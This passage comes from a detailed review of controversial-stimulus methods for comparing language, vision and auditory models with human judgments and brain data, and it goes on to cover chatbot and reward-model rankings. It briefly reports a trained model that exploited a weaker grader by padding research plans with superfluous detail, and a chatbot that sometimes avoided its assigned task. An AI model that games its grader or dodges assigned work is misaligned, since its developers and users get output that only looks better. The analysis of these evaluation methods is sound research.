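The nine models differ in several ways at once. Golan and colleagues note that the three best models were trained only to predict or check words, while BERT and XLM were also trained on other tasks. The researchers suggest that training on word prediction alone may produce a closer match to human judgments.

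RoBERTa's results against BERT are consistent with this suggestion. The two networks have the same architecture, and people sided with RoBERTa in 65 of 100 choices on natural pairs and 60 of 100 on synthetic ones. But RoBERTa also trained for longer and on more text, and either difference could explain its lead. The RNN and the LSTM also learned only to predict words, so if the task matters, it isn't sufficient on its own.

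The four simpler models allow a somewhat better comparison because they all learned from the same text. The LSTM and the RNN also had the same task and number of units. People sided with the LSTM in 84 of 100 choices on natural pairs and 79 of 100 on synthetic ones. This is fairly good evidence that the LSTM's design helped, although the researchers trained only one network of each kind. The more general claim that transformers judge sentences better than recurrent networks has weaker support, because the transformers differed in training text as well as design.

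To identify the causes, researchers would have to train their own models and vary one factor at a time. For example, they could train two copies of the same network on the same text, one with BERT's sentence task and one without, and then search for sentences on which the copies disagree.

### How could the same model predict brain activity so well?

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT-2 explained about 100% of the explainable variance in recordings of people's brain activity as they processed natural sentences. Explainable variance is the variation in a recording that isn't noise, so this seems to leave no room for improvement. Golan and colleagues say their own results contrast starkly with this report.

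The two studies measured different parts of GPT-2. To predict brain activity, researchers fit a linear regression from the network's internal activations for each sentence to the brain recordings. The regression can give weight to the activations that match the brain and ignore the rest. The sentence experiment used GPT-2's final probabilities without fitting anything to the human data. GPT-2 could therefore contain information useful for predicting brain activity and still assign probabilities that people disagree with.

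The other explanation is that, in natural text, features that matter to people occur together with features that don't, so a model can predict human responses from the wrong ones. This is probably why the 2-gram model did well on random pairs. Golan and colleagues predicted that language models would match brain activity much less well if researchers recorded it using sentences chosen to test the match.

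Later work raised doubts about the brain scores. Brain recordings change slowly, so neighbouring moments look alike. If researchers pick the test moments at random, most will have close neighbours in the training data. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) showed that with random splits, a trivial feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted the recordings better than language models did. It also accounted for most of the variance that the language models explained.

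Keeping whole stretches of the recording together avoids this problem, but simple features can still explain a lot. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* tested an untrained copy of the same large version of GPT-2 that Golan and colleagues used. Earlier researchers had taken the surprisingly good scores of untrained transformers as a sign that the architecture itself resembles the brain. With unbroken stretches of data, the position of the words and the rate at which they appeared predicted the recordings as well as the untrained network did, and accounted for over 98% of the variance it explained.

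Even a sound brain score may have little to do with word probabilities. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, found that the representations in a language model that best predicted future words predicted brain activity less well than other representations in the same model. They argue that language models predict brain activity well because they capture many features of language. According to *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, word meanings contribute more to the match than sentence structure does. A network could therefore predict much of the brain's response to a sentence without detecting that "an an antelope" is an error.

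### Would newer models do better?

No one appears to have published a test of these controversial sentences on newer language models, even though the sentences, the human answers and the code are all public. No one seems to have repeated the whole design with a new search for disagreements between larger models, either. The closest evidence comes from studies that used other kinds of sentence pairs.

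*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) reports favourable results for two larger OpenAI models, davinci2 and davinci3, on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. The more improbable a model rated a sentence relative to its partner, the less often people accepted it as grammatical, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67. However, these pairs test known grammatical rules and were chosen without using either model, so they are less likely to expose unexpected errors.

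Newer models don't always match human judgments better. In *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (2025), 126 people rated which of two sentences sounded more natural, across 500 pairs. The GPT-2 family and OLMo 7B, a more recent model, matched the ratings best, ahead of Llama-3 and Mistral. Versions trained to follow instructions often matched them less well than their base versions. Because the study tested word order, it doesn't show whether GPT-2 would keep its lead on the Reddit sentences, but it does suggest that one can't assume a newer model would do better.

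Newer models also fail systematically on some carefully chosen pairs. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether language models rate possible events as more probable than impossible ones. In an invented example, "The astronaut praised the chef" is unlikely but possible, while "The oven praised the chef" is impossible but uses related words. Six models from the Yi and SmolLM families scored 96% or higher when the possible event was typical and the impossible one had unrelated words. They scored between 23% and 36%, well below chance, when the possible event was unusual and unrelated to the context and the impossible one was related to it. All six usually favored the impossible event in these cases, so a search for disagreements among them could easily have missed this weakness.

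## What have tests on images and sounds added?

In the 2020 image study, the networks with the fewest errors on ordinary images were often poor at predicting how people judged controversial ones. Later studies applied the method to faces, more realistic pictures of objects, and sounds.

### Nine networks that read digits

Golan and colleagues compared nine models that classify handwritten digits, all with error rates of 3.2% or less on ordinary test digits. Six are discriminative, meaning they learn only to map images to labels and can rely on any feature that happens to separate a 3 from a 7. Two are generative, meaning they learn what images of each digit look like and classify a new image by estimating how probable that image would be for each digit. The ninth is a capsule network, a type of image classifier, with a modified output. It redraws the image once for each digit and favours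 the digit whose drawing is closest to the original.

For each of the 36 pairs of models, the researchers chose 20 images to which the two models confidently gave conflicting labels. They added 100 ordinary test digits to these 720 images. Thirty people rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present in each image, from 0 to 100%. They could rate several digits high or all ten at zero. The researchers then calculated the correlation between each model's probabilities and each person's ratings, and averaged each model's correlations over the 30 people.

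| Model | Error rate on test digits | Correlation, controversial images | Correlation, ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis by synthesis (generative) | 1.00% | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| Kernel density (generative) | 3.21% | 0.621 | 0.675 |
| Capsule network, redrawing the image | 0.29% | 0.566 | 0.912 |
| Adversarially trained, limit on total change | 1.07% | 0.565 | 0.887 |
| Small VGG, also trained on non-digits | 0.59% | 0.498 | 0.918 |
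| Predictive coding network | 0.42% | 0.490 | 0.921 |
| Adversarially trained, limit on change per pixel | 1.47% | 0.459 | 0.890 |
| Capsule network, usual output | 0.24% | 0.439 | 0.921 |
| Small VGG | 0.47% | 0.434 | 0.919 |

The models' ranking almost reverses between the last two columns. The capsule network with its usual output made the fewest errors on test digits but ranked second to last on controversial images. Analysis by synthesis ranked first on controversial images and second to last on ordinary ones. It also had the highest correlation over all 820 images, 0.699, but only because most of those images were controversial. In a test made up mostly of ordinary digits, the discriminative networks would have ranked above it.

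A correct model of how people read digits should do best on both kinds of image, but no model did. Every model also scored significantly below the lower bound of the noise ceiling across the full set.

The two capsule entries use the same trained network and differ only in how the researchers read out its answer, so differences in training can't explain the gap between their results. Redrawing the image raised the correlation on controversial images from 0.439 to 0.566 and hardly changed it on ordinary digits.

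### Pictures that look like nothing

The images that people could not recognise, which counted against both targeted networks, came mainly from pairs of discriminative networks.

Golan and colleagues tested whether these networks made these mistakes because they had seen only digits. They trained one of them on letters, scrambled digits and patches of photographs as well, so that digits made up only a fifth of its training images. The network still detected digits in meaningless pictures, and its correlation with people's judgments of controversial images rose only from 0.434 to 0.498. The researchers also tried a separate network for each digit, and features reused from a network trained on photographs. Neither seemed to help, but they judged this by looking at the resulting images, without running another experiment.

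When a generative model was paired with a discriminative one, the image almost always looked like the digit that the generative model detected. This is probably because a generative model gives 7 a high probability only if the whole image resembles a 7. A discriminative network may need only a few features, which the search can add without making the image look any different to a person.

### Small photographs of objects

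Handwritten digits are simple, and people produce them with hand movements, so they may not be typical of what people recognise. Golan and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten categories such as cats, horses and trucks. They tested seven models and 30 people on 420 controversial and 60 ordinary images, then ran the experiment again with 30 other people and new images. The two runs gave almost identical results, and the table combines them.

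| Model | Error rate on test photographs | Correlation, controversial images | Correlation, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint energy model (hybrid) | 9.71% | 0.351 | 0.827 |
| Adversarially trained, limit on change per pixel | 12.97% | 0.340 | 0.696 |
| Adversarially trained, limit on total change | 18.38% | 0.337 | 0.622 |
| Predictive coding network | 6.66% | 0.208 | 0.812 |
| VGG-16, first trained on larger photographs | 4.37% | 0.166 | 0.894 |
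| Wide-ResNet | 6.22% | 0.162 | 0.795 |
| Kernel density (generative) | 61.21% | 0.080 | 0.133 |

Analysis by synthesis reportedly doesn't work on CIFAR-10, so the researchers used a hybrid, the joint energy model, which learns both to classify images and to estimate how probable they are. It has the same architecture as the Wide-ResNet, but its correlation with people's judgments of controversial images was more than twice as high. This comparison is slightly less well controlled than the one between the two capsule entries, because the hybrid also adjusts its input 20 times to make it more probable before classifying it, which may account for part of the gain.

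All the correlations on controversial images are low, perhaps partly because of the task. In a pilot, some people gave zeros to every image that wasn't a natural photograph. To prevent this, the instructions told participants that every image would contain hints of at least one category, and to rate a category at 25% or more if anything in the image reminded them of it. This probably led people to name objects in images that looked like nothing to them, which would add noise to the ratings.

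Kriegeskorte concludes in the Zuckerman Institute interview that generative computations play an important role in human vision. The 2020 paper is more cautious and presents this as one interpretation of the results. The digit results support the conclusion fairly well. The object results support it less, because the two adversarially trained networks are discriminative and did not differ significantly from the hybrid on controversial images. The kernel density model is generative and came last, so learning what images look like isn't enough if the model learns it badly.

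### Designing a whole set of faces

Some theories predict how similar two faces will look to people, and a single picture can't test such a prediction. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, extended the method from single images to sets of images. They compared six networks with the same architecture but different training. One had learned to classify objects, two to identify people, and two to compress and rebuild images of faces. The sixth had learned inverse rendering, which means working out from a picture the settings that a 3D graphics program used to draw the face.

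The distance between a network's internal responses to two faces is its prediction of how different the faces will look. Participants saw six pairs of faces at a time and arranged the pairs along a line from "identical" to "maximally different". A network scored well if its distances put the pairs in an order similar to the participants' order.

The researchers wanted a set of faces that would identify the right network whichever one it was. They treated each network in turn as the truth and used it to simulate the answers. A second copy of the same network, trained from different random starting values, then predicted those answers, and so did the five rivals. The search adjusted the faces to maximise

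U = Σ p(m) × f(correlation for network m − correlation for its best rival), where f(x) = −e^(−10x)

Here p(m) is the prior probability that network m is the best, which was the same for all six. The function f penalises confusion much more than it rewards a wide lead. Suppose there are only two networks. If each leads the other by 0.2 when it is correct, U is −0.14. If one leads by 0.5 when it is correct and the other trails by 0.1 when it is correct, the average lead is still 0.2, but U falls to −1.36, because using this set of faces would lead to the wrong choice whenever the second network was correct.

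This is a form of Bayesian experimental design, although it maximises one network's lead over the other networks rather than the expected information gain. Nobody knew in advance which layer would match people best, so the search scored each network by its best layer.

Ninety people took part, 30 for each of three sets of 144 faces. The first set was random, the second was systematic, with pairs spaced evenly from identical faces to very different ones, and the third was controversial. No network was significantly better than all the others on the random or systematic set. On the controversial set, the inverse-rendering network was significantly better than the other five, and a second controversial set gave the same result.

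The systematic set failed to distinguish the six networks, even though the experiment was good by the usual standards. People's answers were very consistent, so the noise ceiling was high, and all six networks came close to it. A researcher who had tested only one of them might have concluded that it explained how people compare faces.

The winning network had an advantage because, as Golan and colleagues acknowledge, the faces in the experiment came from the same 3D program that the network had learned to invert. A later study, *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), also compared six models, with 16 layers each, but its answer is less one-sided. As its title indicates, it credits discriminative training on naturalistic images as well as inverse rendering. With random faces, the early layers of different models made similar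 predictions, but with controversial faces, every layer's predictions were clearly distinct from those of all the other models.

### Four classifiers trained to resist attack

In adversarial training, a network learns from images altered slightly to cause errors, until small alterations no longer change its answers. The adversarially trained networks did comparatively well on controversial photographs in 2020, which raises the question of whether such training makes a classifier categorize images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four robust classifiers (ones that resist such alterations). Two are convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two are transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L. All four sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled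 pictures.

In the 2020 study, pairs of robust networks often produced unrecognisable images. Such images reveal an error, but they test less directly where a network draws the line between a lion and a dog, because its training never covered things that are neither. Reznik and colleagues avoided most of this problem by limiting their search to the possible outputs of BigGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture resembling a photograph.

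The search adjusted 130 of these numbers. In each of up to 500 rounds, it tried 22 lists, measured how strongly the two classifiers disagreed about each resulting picture, and concentrated the next 22 around the lists that produced more disagreement. The search needs only the classifiers' probabilities, so it could also be used on a commercial classifier that reports them.

The researchers used eight categories, including lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship. They made three images for each pair of classifiers and each ordered pair of categories, 1,008 in all. Sixty people judged 168 images each, so every image received ten judgments. Participants chose between the two labels the classifiers favoured and marked each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing.

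| Predictor of a person's choice | Agreement with the person |
|---|---|
| One of the four classifiers, on images made to target it | 48.6–51.3% |
| One of the four classifiers, on images made for the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| One of 17 further robust classifiers | 60.7–73.2% |
| Another participant, on average | 81.3% |
| Majority of the other nine participants, on targeted images | 85.0–86.8% |

On the images made to target them, all four classifiers matched people's choices at a rate statistically indistinguishable from chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous. Even when all ten people agreed on an image, the classifiers matched them only 45.3 to 54.5% of the time. Participants were forced to choose and could not answer "neither", but their answers were too consistent to have been mostly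 guesses.

A score that also accounts for confidence gave a slightly better result for the convolutional networks. On a scale from −1 to 1, ResNet-101 scored 0.10 and ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15, both significantly above zero. The two transformers' scores were not significantly above zero.

### Was the result of 50% inevitable?

Two opponents' scores on their shared images add up to 100%, so the four classifiers' scores had to average 50%.

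The individual scores could have been very different, however, as Reznik and colleagues showed with a simulation. For each classifier, they generated artificial participants who shared its preferences but varied in their answers as much as real people do. The matching classifier then scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on its own targeted images. If one of the four had judged images as people do, it would have scored about 86%, and the other three would have averaged about 38%.

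In the experiment, none of the four models came close to human judgment, and none was clearly better than the others. People's choices in each of the six pairings split between 50–50 and 58–42, and no split differed significantly from an even one.

### Why untargeted classifiers did better

The search uses only its two target classifiers, so a third classifier's answers show how specific the errors are to one network.

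A third classifier that judged these images exactly as people do would agree with them about 86% of the time. One with no tendency to side with people against the mistaken classifier would agree with them about half the time. The 17 further classifiers averaged 67.3%, roughly midway between the two, so some of the errors were specific to the targeted classifier, while others reflect a more general difference between robust classifiers and people.

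Two other comparisons support this reading. The 17 classifiers agreed with one another on only 67.2% of these images, no more than they agreed with people, so they don't seem to share a single non-human way of sorting them. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* also found errors specific to one network, using images and sounds created so that a network responds to them almost exactly as it does to a natural image or sound. According to Reznik and colleagues, the metamers that people had trouble recognising were also hard for other networks to recognise.

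A test that reused images made for other classifiers would therefore have hidden the worst failures of these four.

Individual people may have similar weaknesses, but nobody can search a particular person's visual system for images that fool only that person. Comparing a targeted classifier with an untargeted human is therefore somewhat unfair to the classifier. It is fairer to compare people with the 17 classifiers, which the search didn't target either. These classifiers agreed with a participant 14 percentage points less often than another participant did, so they still differed substantially from people.

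Among the 17 classifiers, Reznik and colleagues found no significant relationship between agreement with people and size, accuracy on ordinary photographs or accuracy under attack. Accuracy under attack was probably unrelated to agreement because adversarial training controls a classifier's answers only very close to its training images. For these classifiers, it allowed each colour value of a pixel to change by at most 4 steps out of 255. Many images that people readily recognise lie far outside that range, and the training does not directly teach classifiers how to label them.

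The researchers used ready-made classifiers with only one trained copy of each, so the study can't show which features of the classifiers' design or training caused the errors. It also covers only one definition of robustness.

### Sounds that separate two models of hearing

The same problem arises in neuroscience with recordings of brain activity. The August 2026 review by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte, *Making models disagree to learn how brains compute*, argues that neural networks are so flexible that very different ones can appear equally consistent with the same data. The remedy, according to the Kriegeskorte Lab's summary, is to test models where they disagree most strongly. Kriegeskorte says in the interview that such tests usually show that all the current models are wrong, but that some are less wrong than others, and that the less wrong ones suggest which theories to develop further.

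Brain recordings make it harder to find controversial stimuli, because a scanner measures thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels, and there isn't time in an experiment to play a separate sound for each. In *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025) looked for one set of sounds that would work for the whole auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound.

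The researchers started with two versions of a network that recognises spoken words against background noise, one with adversarial training and one without. They fitted each version's internal activations to the recorded brain responses, separately for each voxel. With natural sounds, both versions predicted brain activity about equally well. Their predictions were also nearly identical, so the recordings could not have been used to distinguish the versions.

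The researchers then created sounds for which the two versions' predictions were as close to uncorrelated as possible in every voxel. They also required the predicted responses to vary a lot from sound to sound, so that the scanner's noise would not hide the variation. The resulting sounds included speech-like tones and dense clouds of noise. On data from 20 people whose recordings were not used to create the sounds, the two versions' predictions were less correlated for these sounds than for natural sounds in nearly every voxel.

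Uncorrelated predictions conflict less sharply than a 3 and a 7 do, because both can be partly right. But they can't both be very accurate. If two predictions are uncorrelated with each other and have correlations *r*₁ and *r*₂ with the measured response, then

*r*₁² + *r*₂² ≤ 1

So if one prediction has a correlation of 0.8 with the brain's response, the other's can't exceed 0.6.

In a new experiment with six people, the robust network's predictions were slightly more accurate for the controversial sounds than for natural ones, while the standard network's accuracy fell almost to zero. *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2026) reports that the robust network was substantially better in every region tested, and that this difference did not appear at all with natural sounds.

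This result is compatible with the failure of the four robust image classifiers, because the two studies made different comparisons. Skrill and colleagues compared a robust network with a standard one, whereas Reznik and colleagues compared robust classifiers with each other and with people. A robust network can be much closer to people than a standard network and still be far from human. The 2020 results on small photographs fit this too, since the adversarially trained networks had correlations of about 0.34 with people on controversial images, compared with 0.16 to 0.21 for the other discriminative networks. The auditory study also fitted its predictions to each voxel, while the image classifiers were tested on how well their own final answers matched people's.

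## Can the method test chatbots and reward models?

The method can rank both chatbots and reward models, but a difference between two chatbots is much weaker evidence of an error. When two language models rank a pair of sentences in opposite orders, one of them must be wrong. Two chatbots may write different answers to the same request that are both good, so someone has to decide which is better. Reward models score answers that other models have written, so two of them can contradict each other by preferring opposite answers to the same question.

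### Two different answers can both be good

Even a factual question can have several good answers. One chatbot may explain the glow of hot metal with a formula and another with a table of colours, and both may be correct.

Disagreement can still be a warning sign. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that force a chatbot to choose between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph that promises a company's board a 50% saving, with no caveats. They then had three AI evaluators judge, by majority vote, whether the answers of five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published rules for its models.

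| Requests | All five answers passed | Some failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among the five models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

Strong disagreement made a failure far more likely, but on 17.9% of the requests with strong disagreement, every answer passed. For example, when a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others only refused, and the evaluators passed them all. On 5.1% of the requests every answer failed, which asking a person only to pick the better of two answers would not have revealed.

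The rule that two models' error rates add up to at least their disagreement rate therefore doesn't apply to chatbots. A large difference between two chatbots' answers only makes it more likely that people will clearly prefer one.

### How Feng and colleagues ran the competition

Feng and colleagues built separate pools of instructions for scientific knowledge, mathematics, writing and programming. They took 3,000 instructions per skill from existing test sets and had three chatbots rewrite them over ten rounds, which produced 30,000 new ones. Rewriting reduces the risk that a chatbot has already seen an instruction during training. However, the three chatbots that rewrote the instructions, GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini-Pro and GPT-3.5-Turbo, also competed, finishing first, second and fourth. They may have been better than most of the others, but the experiment can't rule out that they had an advantage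 on instructions they had written themselves.

Eight chatbots answered all 30,000 instructions for each skill. The researchers then used an OpenAI program to turn every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They measured how similar two answers were by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. For each pair of chatbots, a program selected the instruction with the lowest value of

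similarity of the two answers + λ × similarity of the instruction to those already selected

and repeated this until it had ten. The second term keeps the selection varied, and the number λ sets how much variety counts. Suppose λ is 1 and the program has already selected a request for a sonnet. A request for a limerick produces answers with a similarity of 0.70 and is itself 0.90 similar to the sonnet request, for a total of 1.60. A request for a science fair schedule produces answers with a similarity of 0.75 and is 0.72 similar to the sonnet request, for a total of 1.47. The program selects the schedule, although the two limericks differ more. (These figures are invented.) In the actual writing test, four of the ten instructions that Feng and colleagues examined asked for poetry when they left the second term out. With the term included, almost every instruction set a different kind of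 task.

Embedding similarity is a crude way to find errors. Two solutions to a maths problem can be nearly identical except for the final number, so their similarity will be high even though one is wrong, while two correct solutions can be less similar because they use different methods. The selected maths answers did differ in both their reasoning and their arithmetic, but the program could not favour the differences that led to a wrong result. The choice of similarity measure seems to have little effect on the final ranking, at least for writing tasks. When the researchers replaced the embeddings with two other measures, one of them a similarity score from GPT-4, only neighbouring chatbots changed places.

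Eight chatbots form 28 pairs, so ten instructions per pair required 280 comparisons for each skill. Thirteen volunteers, all graduate students in computer science, read the instruction and both answers, then picked the better answer or declared a tie. The scoring does not distinguish ties between two good answers from ties between two bad ones, though a developer would want to know the difference.

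### From choices to a ranking

The researchers turned the choices into ratings with the Elo system, which chess players use. It first calculates the score that chatbot A should expect against chatbot B:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

After each comparison, A's rating changes by 4 × (actual score − expected score), where a win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. For example, a chatbot rated 1132 has an expected score of 0.80 against one rated 894, so its rating rises by 0.8 points if it wins, falls by 1.2 if it ties and falls by 3.2 if it loses.

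Because the final ratings depend on the order of the comparisons, Feng and colleagues drew 1,000 random resamples of the results, calculated the ratings for each and averaged them.

| Chatbot | Overall | Knowledge | Mathematics | Writing | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 1132 | 1065 | 1123 | 1162 | 1103 |
| Gemini-Pro | 1107 | 1091 | 1094 | 1097 | 1085 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 1035 | 1047 | 1087 | 1025 | 971 |
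| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1034 | 988 | 1069 | 976 | 1095 |
| WizardLM-13B | 937 | 986 | 823 | 1001 | 961 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 932 | 967 | 939 | 918 | 963 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 929 | 924 | 998 | 861 | 958 |
| Vicuna-13B | 894 | 932 | 869 | 962 | 865 |

These early-2024 chatbots are now long out of date, so their ranking is mainly useful as a test of the method. The first five places matched those on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots' answers, but the last three were in a different order. This is good evidence that the method can reproduce a ranking that took a very large number of public votes.

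Most of the selected writing instructions were open-ended, and the judges tended to prefer longer answers with more detail. GPT-4-Turbo, which ranked first in writing, averaged 454.8 words per answer, and ChatGLM3-6B, which ranked last, averaged 221.2. A chatbot may therefore get a low writing rating because its answers are short, which isn't an error unless the user wanted something longer.

Some comparisons exposed clear mistakes, even by the winner, GPT-4-Turbo. It wrote faulty code that also exceeded an explicit 15-line limit, and it sometimes avoided the task it was given.

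### Are ten instructions per pair enough?

Feng and colleagues write in the abstract of the 2025 version that the method "reliably achieves" the correct ranking with a minimum set of instructions. The main evidence comes from mathematics, where they could compare the ranking with the chatbots' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers. They also tried random selection and two methods that use the probabilities the chatbots assign to words. Gemini-Pro didn't provide those probabilities, so this test covered seven chatbots. The rank correlations below are calculated from the published rankings, where 1 means a perfect match with GSM8K.

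| How the instructions were selected | Rank correlation with GSM8K | Highest rating minus lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Least similar answers | 0.96 | 355 |
| KL divergence (uses word probabilities) | 0.82 | 79 |
| Random | 0.79 | 81 |
| Cross-entropy (uses word probabilities) | 0.68 | 71 |

Selecting the least similar answers ranked the chatbots in the same order as GSM8K did, except for the bottom two, whose GSM8K accuracies were close (11.3% and 13.5%). It also spread the ratings more than four times as widely as random selection did, so people must have preferred the same chatbots much more consistently. Random selection left the chatbots in third, fourth and fifth place nearly tied, with ratings of 1007, 1007 and 1000.

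This supports the claim that the selected comparisons are more informative, but it is only one test with seven chatbots. Another random selection might do better or worse. The method is also least necessary for mathematics, because a computer can mark the answers. Writing has no such answer key, and human judgment is hardest to replace there.

The method also takes more work than "ten instructions" suggests. Seven chatbots form 21 pairs, so at ten instructions per pair, people had to make 210 comparisons. Before that, each chatbot had to answer 30,000 instructions. The method saves human effort by using much more computing.

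Feng and colleagues also checked whether fewer than ten instructions per pair would give the same ranking. With eight or more, the ranking was identical to the one from ten, and with six or seven its correlation with that ranking was above 0.95. But the eight instructions are among the ten, so the two rankings share 80% of their data and would be similar even if both were wrong. A better check would be to select ten different instructions per pair from a new pool and see whether the ranking stays the same.

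Adding a chatbot takes fairly little work because the existing comparisons remain valid. A ninth chatbot would need ten new comparisons against each of the other eight, or 80 per skill. The total still grows quickly with the number of chatbots. For a large field, Feng and colleagues suggest having a language model make a rough ranking first, so that people need to compare the new chatbot only with those ranked closest to it.

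### Why errors in reward models matter

Developers train chatbots to write answers that a reward model scores highly, so if the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the chatbot may learn to produce it.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using a copy of the original model as the grader. The grader's scores rose throughout training, but scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped rising after about 120 steps. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the weaker grader may have wrongly rewarded. The researchers used the two graders' disagreement about the same plans to decide when to stop training.

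The maximum discrepancy competition for reward models is designed to find such disagreements. Luo and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts from rewritten versions of six test sets and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. This gave ten pairs of answers per prompt, or 10,000 in total. Ten reward models scored every answer. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, a program selected the ten pairs of answers on which the two models differed most, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the resulting 450 cases.

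### A large discrepancy isn't always a contradiction

Reward models use different scales, so Luo and colleagues first rescaled each model's scores to run from 0, its lowest score in the whole collection, to 1, its highest. For answers 1 and 2, the discrepancy between reward models A and B is then

D = | [A's score for 1 − A's score for 2] − [B's score for 1 − B's score for 2] |

The vertical bars mean that any minus sign is dropped. Each bracket shows which answer a model prefers and by how much, so D is large when the two models' preferences differ a lot. But they can differ a lot in strength while pointing in the same direction, as these invented scores show:

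| Case | A's scores for 1 and 2 | B's scores for 1 and 2 | A prefers | B prefers | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.55 and 0.50 | 1, by 0.90 | 1, by 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Second | 0.70 and 0.40 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 1, by 0.30 | 2, by 0.30 | 0.60 |

Both models prefer answer 1 in the first case, so that case can't show which model is right. The models contradict each other only in the second case, but the formula ranks the first one higher. A contradiction is certain only when D is above 1, because two models that prefer the same answer can differ by at most 1 (when one prefers it by the full range and the other barely prefers it).

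The procedure gives neither model a win when both agree with Claude or both disagree with it. A case like the first one therefore wastes a judgment but doesn't distort the models' ranking. The procedure could easily avoid such cases by selecting only pairs on which the two models prefer opposite answers, then ranking those pairs by the weaker of the two preferences. The image study used the smallest of several numbers for the same reason.

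All five examples that Luo and colleagues publish have a D between 0.60 and 0.83, so D alone doesn't prove a contradiction in any of them. The individual scores show that all five are contradictions, though in some, one model's preference is much weaker than the other's. In one, about the light that hot metals emit, the reward model ArmoRM preferred the second answer by 0.673 and its opponent preferred the first by only 0.097. Claude chose the second, so the opponent lost the case because of a very weak preference. In another, about stopping an aggressive cat, the commentary describes both reward models as preferring the same answer, although one of them gave that answer a lower score (0.817) than the alternative (0.883).

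Rescaling also lets one extreme score shrink the differences between a model's other scores. If most of a reward model's scores lie between −5 and 5 but a single answer gets −95, the range becomes 100, and a difference of 4 shrinks to 0.04. That model's rescaled scores will then barely differ on nearly every pair, and the selection will depend mostly on the other model's scores.

Unlike the selection in the chatbot competition, this one doesn't account for variety, so several of the ten cases for a pair of reward models can come from the same prompt or involve the same weakness.

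### How the ten reward models did

Luo and colleagues converted the wins into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to Elo. It assigns each reward model a number, and the probability that A beats B is

1 / (1 + e^(B's number − A's number))

| Reward model | Bradley–Terry number | Agreement with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 2.488 | 91.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.271 | 74.8% |
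| Reward-Model-Mistral-7B | 0.753 | 65.3% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.065 | 49.9% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.000 | 48.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.185 | 44.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | −0.455 | 37.6% |
| Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large | −0.507 | 36.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | −1.007 | 26.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | −1.059 | 24.9% |

By this formula, the first model would beat the second in 77% of their decisive cases and the last in 97%.

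The ten agreement rates average 49.9%. If the two reward models contradicted each other in every case, Claude would side with exactly one of them each time and the average would be 50%. The result is therefore consistent with nearly all the cases being contradictions. It doesn't prove this, because cases on which both models agreed would also leave the average at 50% if Claude sided with them half the time. A rate of 24.9% doesn't mean that a reward model is usually wrong about ordinary answers, because these cases were chosen to make the models disagree.

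An agreement rate of 91.6% is impossible with 450 cases if every case counts. Each reward model takes part in 90 of them, so agreeing with Claude on 82 would give 91.1%, and agreeing on 83 would give 92.2%. The rates may come from a larger set of 4,500 cases that Claude also judged, with 100 for each pair of reward models.

The reward model study gives better evidence than the chatbot study that few cases are enough. Luo and colleagues varied the number of cases per pair of reward models from 2 to 100, and the ranking from 5 cases was very close to the ranking from 100. The smaller set was a twentieth the size of the larger one, so shared data can't explain much of the similarity. They also repeated the procedure five times with new random samples of prompts and language models, and most reward models kept the same place or moved by one. When they selected ten cases per pair at random instead,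 the rankings varied much more from run to run.

Even a stable ranking can be misleading about ordinary use, because the procedure selects only the largest disagreements. Suppose two reward models disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 pairs of answers. A is right on 8 of the 10 largest disagreements, but B is right on 600 of the other 990. A wins the competition, although B is more accurate overall, being right on 602 of the 1,000 disagreements. Judging all the disagreements, or a random sample of them, would avoid this problem. The largest ones may still deserve extra attention, because training pushes a chatbot towards answers that its reward model greatly overrates.

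### Why did the order change from RewardBench 2?

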